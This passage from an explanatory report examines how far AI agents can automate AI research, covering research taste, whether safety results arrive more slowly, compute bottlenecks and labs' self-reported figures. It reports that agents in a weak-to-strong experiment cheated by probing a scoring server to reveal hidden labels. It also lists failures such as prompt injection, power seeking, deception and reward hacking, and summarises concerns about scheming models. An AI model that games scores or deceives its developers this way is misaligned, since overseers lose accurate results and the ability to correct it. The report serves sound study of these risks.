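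Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review agents' proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings, so most were probably weak rather than good ideas that everyone else had missed. But those ratings are also an early sign, and experts can be wrong about unfashionable ideas. The comparison also slightly favours the human authors, who could read papers published after the agents' cutoff.

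Trehan and Chopra tested a smaller choice, the next step in a project. They made 80 pairs from 19 machine learning papers. Each pair had a next step that a paper's authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. Eight models saw the pairs in both orders and chose the recommended step both times for between 45.0% and 67.5% of pairs, where random guessing would give 25%. Always picking the option worded more like the project description would have given 80%. Ten people who tried some of the pairs chose the recommended step 61.1% of the time, but they saw each pair only once, so guessing would have given 50%.

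None of these results shows whose choice was better. Trehan and Chopra say they don't treat the authors' recommendations as correct, and nobody has followed both options to compare the outcomes. Benchmark scores show more reliably which of two finished ideas works better, and Mule and colleagues trained a model to predict them, but these scores don't measure the eventual payoff of a research direction.

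### Judging one step at a time

A research project consists of many small decisions, and some can be judged within hours. This let Anthropic compare its models' next steps with those of researchers at 129 detours. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The choice of moments matters a great deal. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had already been strong, the Claude judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time. Suppose that these figures hold for the best model and that a share *q* of all decisions are detours. The model's step would then be better in

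$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

of all decisions. If half of them were detours, that would be 42%. The model would beat the researcher overall only if more than 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours, which seems unlikely for an experienced person. It could still be useful as a second opinion when someone is stuck, if the researcher could tell when that was.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because the models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. A judge who knows the outcome may also call a reasonable risk a mistake because it failed.

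*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the results of proposed experiments instead of opinions about them. A model proposed experiments on eight research tasks, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them on one GPU for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same rules. Their best attempt on each task set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning roughly that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The margin of error was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

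Since December 2025, the models' efficiency in reaching good results has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, which don't account for speed, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to check, and scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop could be chance. They found no component that was new to the literature in the models' 540 final submissions or in the human experts' work. This suggests that 40 hours on one GPU is too small a test to bring out original ideas from anyone.

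### An open question and six days

Kirgis and colleagues tested a longer stretch of research. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One was about describing and controlling the personalities of language models, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model for tables. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own inference, and GPUs for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers as if for a conference.

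They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing broken GPU servers and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The researchers also found the agents' initial ideas sensible and close to their own first attempts.

The agents gave up on those ideas too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours still left, and wrote a paper arguing that no good method existed. Both relied on small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. A method that needs better data or a more careful design will often fail such a test, much as a mixture of experts would have shown nothing useful in a tiny network.

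More time probably wouldn't have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their inference budget unspent. An AI reviewer rejected their drafts in every round and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything. A reviewer that could recognise quality might be able to train other systems to do better research.

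A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways, except that this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The study is small. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing to report. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check their reading of the logs.

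### Is taste just another skill?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that taste may matter less than people think, because ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Jack Clark makes the same case in *Automating AI Research* and bets that even fairly uncreative systems could keep improving themselves, though more slowly. His view isn't independent of Anthropic's, because he co-founded the company and helped write its essay. He also sees a reason for doubt, which is that he has seen no more impressive machine insight in the ten years since the Go program AlphaGo played a move in 2016 that no expert had expected.

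The opposing argument is that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers, but nobody can check a choice of research direction for years. The available substitutes for that check mostly reward agreement with other researchers. They help screen out bad ideas, but the most valuable judgements are those that turn out right when most of the field disagrees. Anthropic acknowledges that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more data and computing power.

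The disagreement is about whether skill at short decisions carries over to long ones. The best evidence that it doesn't carry over automatically comes from Claude Opus 4.8, which took both kinds of test. It was 0.84 times as efficient as the best human experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's short tasks, but its work on two open questions in Kirgis and colleagues' study was clearly rejected both times. Opus 5.5 is almost three times as efficient as Opus 4.8 on the short tasks, so repeating the two open questions with it would show whether the longer work improves at a similar rate.

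The choice of a direction is harder to test, but researchers could avoid the wait by using past choices. They could train a model only on text written before 2017, have it choose which of that year's directions to fund, and compare its choices with what happened. The outcomes are already known, though someone would have to list the failures. The model would have much less training text than current ones, and each year supplies only a few directions whose value is now clear. Even so, a few dozen of these past choices would be better evidence of long-term taste than thousands of citations from last year.

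## Does safety research wait longer for its results than capability research?

Some safety research gets results as quickly as capability research, but many of its most important questions take longer to answer, and a few can't be answered until after a model is released. Agents can test a fix for a known fault, such as a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, in under two hours. It takes longer to find out whether a model will behave well during a task that lasts days, or whether a method for supervising today's models will work on much more capable ones.

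Most of the evidence is about alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Capability research tries to make AI systems better at tasks.

### Why safety might fall behind

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described two feedback loops in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). In the first, more capable AI helps developers build still more capable AI. In the second, AI helps people make AI safe. He most fears that the first loop will accelerate while the second still depends on a small number of slow human researchers.

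His reason is that people judge different kinds of research in different ways. Some research has a single score to improve, such as a language model's loss, and capability research includes a lot of this "number go up" work. Sciences such as biology have no single score, but experiments eventually settle most disputes. In philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue, and they may still disagree decades later. Some alignment research is like this, such as debates over whether a plan would control an AI system that nobody has built yet.

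*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* commented that developers can ultimately check capability against revenue, but can check alignment only against fallible human judgement.

Faster agents would help safety research less if its experiments take longer to run. When an agent prepares a trial in ten minutes instead of two hours, a loop with two-hour trials runs nearly twice as fast. But if a safety experiment has to follow an agent through two days of work, each round is only 4% faster.

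But Carlsmith writes mostly about results that are hard to judge, which is a different problem from results that arrive late. Revenue is easy to measure but takes months or years to arrive. A philosophical argument takes an hour to read, but its readers may never learn whether it was right. Faster agents and more machines can't shorten that wait, because no experiment would show whether the argument was right.

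### Capability research also waits

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that researchers take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm really improved a model. The quick scores in capability research are mostly proxies.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the experimental part of alignment research. Tests on an AI model run at computer speed, unlike tests on living animals, and often need much less compute than capability experiments. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix models that flatter their users or cheat on tests, because these problems get in the way of capability research. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest of alignment research. For example, researchers could have two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and check whether a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the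 right one.

He also gives two reasons why safety results might take longer. First, ordinary pretraining might produce models that scheme, meaning that they secretly work against their developers. Researchers would then have to try different kinds of pretraining, and each trial could take as long as a pretraining run. Second, a bug in a capability experiment only wastes a run, but a mistake in the argument that a powerful system is safe to use may leave no chance to try again. Developers should therefore demand stronger evidence before they act on a safety result, and collecting it takes time even when each test is quick.

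### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic tested how fast alignment research can go when progress can be measured with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. A small model, the weak teacher, labels a set of examples and makes mistakes. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The teacher represents people, and the student represents a future AI system more capable than they are.

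The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{teacher}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has recovered half the gap.

The teacher had half a billion weights and the student had four billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. Their computing and inference cost about $18,000.

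The agents worked seven times the 112 hours that two researchers would have put in over seven eight-hour days. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which let them choose methods that happened to suit the test questions. Some cheated by changing the answer to a single question and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic's public announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the team disqualified the cheating it detected.

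The agents' best method also worked on two new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the half-point gain was within the noise. The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical write-up it had recovered 78% of the gap. The 97% method therefore seems never to have been tested in production.

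The project is evidence that alignment research isn't slow by nature, because agents made rapid progress once they had a score. But the researchers could calculate that score only because they already had the correct labels, which people supervising a system more capable than themselves won't have. Each trial of the proxy took two hours, but no one can measure progress on the goal itself, control over a more capable system, until someone builds such a system.

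Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capability research. It hopes a good general method for weak-to-strong supervision could train agents to judge those problems too.

### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested a similar approach on ten faults that already had public benchmarks.

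| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states things it has the information to know are false |
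| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Changes what it writes because of a person's demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring model checked their code before every run.

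Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new model had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which falls sharply if a method does poorly on even one benchmark. Fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

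The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the methods helped with almost every failure.

The team tried roughly 150 methods per failure in at most 48 hours, so one agent spent at most about 1.6 hours on each method. This is about as fast as the post-training trials in the Athanor campaign. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks automatically. So when a failure has a benchmark, safety research is no slower than comparable capability research.

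### What the comparison with 28 people shows

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write up an idea, which the team then implemented, training the model three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers.

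Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, so it is probably too high. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better than the people in the study.

The study therefore compared people who had no feedback with agents that had plenty. The agents tried about three methods an hour and had tried about 20 by the time they passed the best human idea, while the people had offered about four per failure. The result is good evidence that quick feedback helps, but weak evidence on whether the agents have better ideas. A fairer test would give people the same scoring system for the same 48 hours.

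A second experiment compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, but in the weak-to-strong project, giving each agent a different starting point had helped a great deal. The later agents began with a shared literature survey, which may have made the extra guidance less useful.

Claude Sonnet 5 also tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The comparison favours the agent because the search used the same kind of audit that produced the final scores. Still, this is better evidence that automated alignment work can help a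 large model than the Sonnet 4 test was.

### Minutes, days and after release

The wait for a safety result depends on how often a failure occurs, how long it takes to appear, and whether the model being studied exists yet.

| Safety question | Time to an answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model fall for a known jailbreak? | Minutes | A fixed set of prompts and an automatic judge |
| Does a new training method reduce that failure? | One to two hours | Half an hour of training, then scoring |
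| Does an agent start to misbehave during a two-day task? | At least two days | The task has to run |
| Does a model have a rare fault that nobody has thought to test? | Possibly only after release | Real users create conditions that testers didn't |
| Does a supervision method work on a system more capable than its supervisors? | When such a system exists | No stand-in settles it |

The times in the first three rows are estimates. The last two rows are based on argument, because nobody has published a dated record of a fault that could be found only through release.

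Rare failures are slow to rule out because most tests show nothing. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in less than a share *p* of conversations, a tester needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

conversations without a failure. For a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, that is three million. A developer could run that many short conversations in parallel, but the result would only apply to the kinds of conversation in the test. A service with 100 million conversations a day would meet the same fault about 100 times a day.

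Long tasks take far more machine time to test. Ruling out a fault that occurs in one of every thousand two-day tasks takes about 3,000 clean runs, or 6,000 machine-days. The test takes two days on 3,000 machines and two months on 100. Each attempted fix would need the same test.

Chen and colleagues expect long waits for results to slow alignment research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because training took half an hour and the benchmarks didn't change, but harder failures may appear only in work that lasts for days. The researchers also don't know whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They suggest training a model to predict which fixes will work, so that only the most promising ones go through long tests.

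They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test. This could matter more than faster agents, because a failure that took months to discover would take minutes to check for. The first discovery would still be slow. A model that forecast new failures before release might help, but it would have to learn from the failures of past generations of models, and there have been few generations.

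Automated safety loops can't avoid this problem by checking more strictly for known failures. *ReSI* (2026), a system that repeatedly retrains a model to be safer, checks each update against a fixed test. Such a test can stop an update that worsens a measured property, but it can't detect a fault it doesn't measure.

Anthropic worries that rare faults in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. It wants developers to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. A slowdown would help most with the questions that take longest to answer, because researchers would have time to run more long tests and to study released models for longer before the next generation replaces them.

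## Does the slowest step set the pace of AI progress as a whole?

The slowest step sets the pace of a single project, but a laboratory runs many projects at once and can often shorten the slow step too. How much slow experiments hold back AI progress depends mainly on whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, which economists haven't settled. AI companies report that agents are doing far more work than a year ago, but Anthropic estimates that its research is still less than twice as fast as it would be without AI.

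### Amdahl's law in a laboratory

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a partial improvement helps. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

*S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. For example, if a research loop consists of a decision and a month-long trial, making the decision faster barely shortens the loop. A laboratory's work has more steps, as in this made-up 100-day project.

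| Step | Days at first | Coding 10 times as fast | Everything except the runs 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and debug code | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Choose experiments and read results | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Review changes | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for runs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 46 |

Faster coding makes the project 1.6 times as fast. Speeding up all the other human work as well makes it 2.2 times as fast, and waiting then takes up 87% of the project's time. Even if the human work took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast.

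The step that limits progress most changes over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on agents inside the company, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort, and that compute may matter more as other obstacles disappear. The technology news site The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Automation may reduce some of that work too. When Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on old changes to its code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

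### Why the limit can move

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow step takes a fixed amount of time, but machine learning researchers can often shorten the step they are waiting for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-day experiment would take 12 days a year later if the same gains applied to it. Quick loops supply some of these gains. For example, AlphaEvolve's kernel shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

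Developers have tended to use such savings to train bigger models, so the longest training runs now take more time even though the cost of reaching any given result has fallen. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, a limit the trend would reach around 2027.

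Laboratories can also pursue many directions at once. Thirty independent projects, each with month-long trials, deliver about one result a day after the first month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this reasoning to technology in general, arguing that a fixed lag of a few years between research effort and technological progress would delay a burst of progress but not prevent it.

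That holds for a delay that occurs once. If each improvement also speeds up the search for the next, the delay comes back in every cycle and lowers the growth rate itself. Suppose that research output *x* grows in proportion to its level one delay τ earlier, at a rate *r*. Its long-run growth rate λ then satisfies

$$\lambda = r\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

With *r* set at 3 per year, purely for illustration, the results are as follows.

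| Delay before an improvement feeds back | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 20-fold |
| 1 month | 12-fold |
| 3 months | 6.5-fold |
| 1 year | 2.9-fold |

Output still grows when verification takes a year, so slow verification doesn't stop the loop. But shortening the delay from three months to one month nearly doubles growth over a year, a much larger effect than if the delay postponed growth only once.

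Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, which counts against a hard limit because a laboratory needn't wait years for the next great idea. But Anthropic also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how fast experiments run, how many run at once and how soon results arrive. The argument therefore answers the worry about research taste but not the worry about waiting for results.

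In Anthropic's cautious scenario, people spend most of their time setting directions, which makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 20-fold, even if everything else became almost instant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how this limit could rise as better technology steadily shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out experimental compute, which the paper acknowledges could hold back progress.

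### Can researchers replace experimental compute?

A laboratory with ten times as many capable researchers, human or artificial, but the same number of chips could design experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and drop weak ideas sooner. But it might not have enough chips to test all its ideas.

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how much the ratio of two inputs changes, in per cent, when their relative price changes by 1%. A company that responds to cheaper compute by using far more of it per researcher has a high σ. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements, so a shortage of either eventually holds back the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute *K* and labour *L* into research effort *F* with the standard formula

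$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where γ is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens to research effort when compute stays fixed and γ is one half.

| σ | With 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
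| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is identical to Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work can be sped up. Anyone who applies Amdahl's law to a laboratory is therefore assuming that its inputs are quite strong complements.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024, using 27 data points that each cover one company in one year. In their first model, research effort depends on the total amount of research compute, and σ was 2.58. In their second, it depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ was −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero means that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

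The models give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much. While these prices were changing, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Measured by the price of a unit of compute, they bought much more as it became cheaper, as people do with substitutes. But because frontier-sized experiments became more expensive, the same spending could also suggest that companies couldn't do without them.

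So the economic dispute is about whether a small experiment can stand in for a large one. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well researchers extrapolate from small runs. If that factor stays constant, it has no effect on σ or on whether progress runs away. The conclusion could change if AI systems became steadily better than people at extrapolating.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption also makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. When they calculated compute prices another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to make the inputs complements. They prefer the data behind the first model but note that, if that model were correct, adding the size of the training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate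 so much.

Some other evidence favours the second model. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms have improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. A laboratory confined to small experiments might miss much of the progress at the frontier. But developers may have found improvements that suit large models because they were building large models, and with a fixed supply of chips they might look for different improvements.

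Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates inconclusive. They would like companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Where research compute goes

Most research compute is spent outside final training runs, according to the newest estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases this on company accounts and estimates of the compute behind released models.

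| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77% to 90% paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu don't separate these, so the share for experiments alone is lower by an unknown amount. They also measured spending, and experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computation because failed jobs and gaps between runs make them use chips less efficiently. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% without that family of models.

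These shares imply that other research at OpenAI in 2024 used about nine times as much as the final runs, far from the third that Whitfill and Wu assumed. The two ratios may be based on different definitions of training. An equally large error everywhere wouldn't affect σ, but one that changed over time could.

A laboratory's longest wait and its largest expense therefore come from different parts of its work. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about as much as 35 days of its average research spending. If agents halved the compute required for all the other work, they would free nearly five times as much as the final runs used. The final runs would still take as long as before unless the company moved the freed chips to them.

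### Could the feedback sustain itself?

A software intelligence explosion is a runaway loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this is possible. They think past research effort has improved algorithms fast enough that the loop could outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Training a system from scratch takes months, and testing algorithms often requires a lot of compute, which could slow the loop. They respond that better algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so each round of improvement could shorten the next.

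Forethought's follow-up note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treats the compute bottleneck as one of the strongest objections to this argument. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the strength of that objection depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that returns to research are high enough, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits how much research effort can contribute, and an explosion can happen only if each discovery makes the next one much easier. But then a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which they find implausible.

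Ho and Whitfill calculated a middle case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 1 and gave compute two thirds of the weight in research. With compute and labour both growing, algorithms have recently improved about as fast as the combined research effort has grown, a return close to 1. With compute fixed, only labour, with its one-third weight, adds to that growth, so the return falls to about a third, whereas a self-sustaining loop needs a return above 1.

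Cunningham and colleagues give the most explicit test, though a rough one. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

where ε is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra index point, and 6.5 reflects how much the index rises when algorithms improve. Assuming that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have been tripling every year, the return to research is 1 and ε has to exceed 0.15.

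Over a year, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven index points. If each point raised research effort by about 15%, seven points would nearly triple it, which is as much as effort has had to grow to keep progress steady. At 9% per point, effort would less than double, and the company would have to make up the difference with more people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of model improvement in the recent past raised output by about 9%. Anthropic staff reported producing about four times as much with Claude, and Anthropic's best models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was doubtful. A 9% gain per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. The true number is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only part of research effort. But 9% is an average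 over a period in which the benefit was growing, so today's value could be higher. They conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet but may be getting closer.

Their model also predicts that AI will speed up some parts of research much more than others. If training needs two processes whose compute costs add up, overall efficiency *A* follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

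This is Amdahl's law again, applied to algorithms instead of time. Suppose both processes use the same resources at first, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvement can never make the whole more than twice as efficient. Progress would come in a "growth spurt" and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where checking takes few resources, as in running finished models faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Some quick loops also have a limit. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

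### What the laboratories report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published figures on how much of their research AI does. Both companies collected the data and chose the definitions themselves.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 eight-hour days are 24.8 hours of combined agent time, much of it from agents running in parallel. Three agents working for eight hours and 25 agents working for one hour produce about the same figure, so it measures the volume of work, not how soon results arrived.

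OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, but the company notes that its compute also grew substantially. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, and that about half of that year's compute went to research and training. More chips would have allowed more experiments per person even without agents. The figure measures throughput, so each experiment may have taken as long as before.

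The third figure is more relevant to delay. Over the preceding six months, among successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. An agent that gets stuck at midnight may wait until morning for help, so interventions can add hours to a loop that otherwise runs by itself. OpenAI doesn't report how long the agents waited.

An interruption at OpenAI in August hints that chips were scarcer than ideas. New security rules on 7 August restricted work on Astra, the company's most capable model, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments ready to run, as we would expect if compute was the limit. But OpenAI doesn't say how useful the replacement work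 was, so the chips may have been busy without producing much progress.

Anthropic measures who does the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It leads or closely collaborates on at least 90% of the work, but works with full autonomy in none of the areas measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An agent can lead a task that takes a month to show its result, so the 26% figure is not direct evidence about latency.

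The figure closest to the overall pace is much lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report says AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

| Self-reported figure | What it measures | Does it bear on latency? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | Volume of agent work | No |
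| Record experiments per experimenter (OpenAI) | Throughput | No |
| People stepped in on over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks (OpenAI) | Dependence on people | Indirectly, through waits for help |
| Claude leads 26% of AI research work (Anthropic) | Division of labour | No |
| 8 times as much code merged per engineer as in 2024 (Anthropic) | Volume of code | No |
| Research less than twice as fast as without AI (Anthropic) | Overall pace | Yes, together with everything else |

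Amdahl's law connects the large figures with the small one. In March 2026, the median of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that Claude let them produce four times as much. If that work had become four times as fast and research as a whole less than twice as fast, then

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/4} < 2$$

and *p* is below two thirds. At least a third of the original research time would then have seen no speedup, and waiting for experiments is an obvious candidate for part of it.

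The calculation is only as reliable as the staff's estimates, which Anthropic expects to be somewhat high. If the true gain was twofold, the overall limit would hold even without a slow step. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Timing the steps directly would be more reliable, but neither company's figures include how long an experiment waits for chips, how long it runs, or how long its result sits before someone acts on it.
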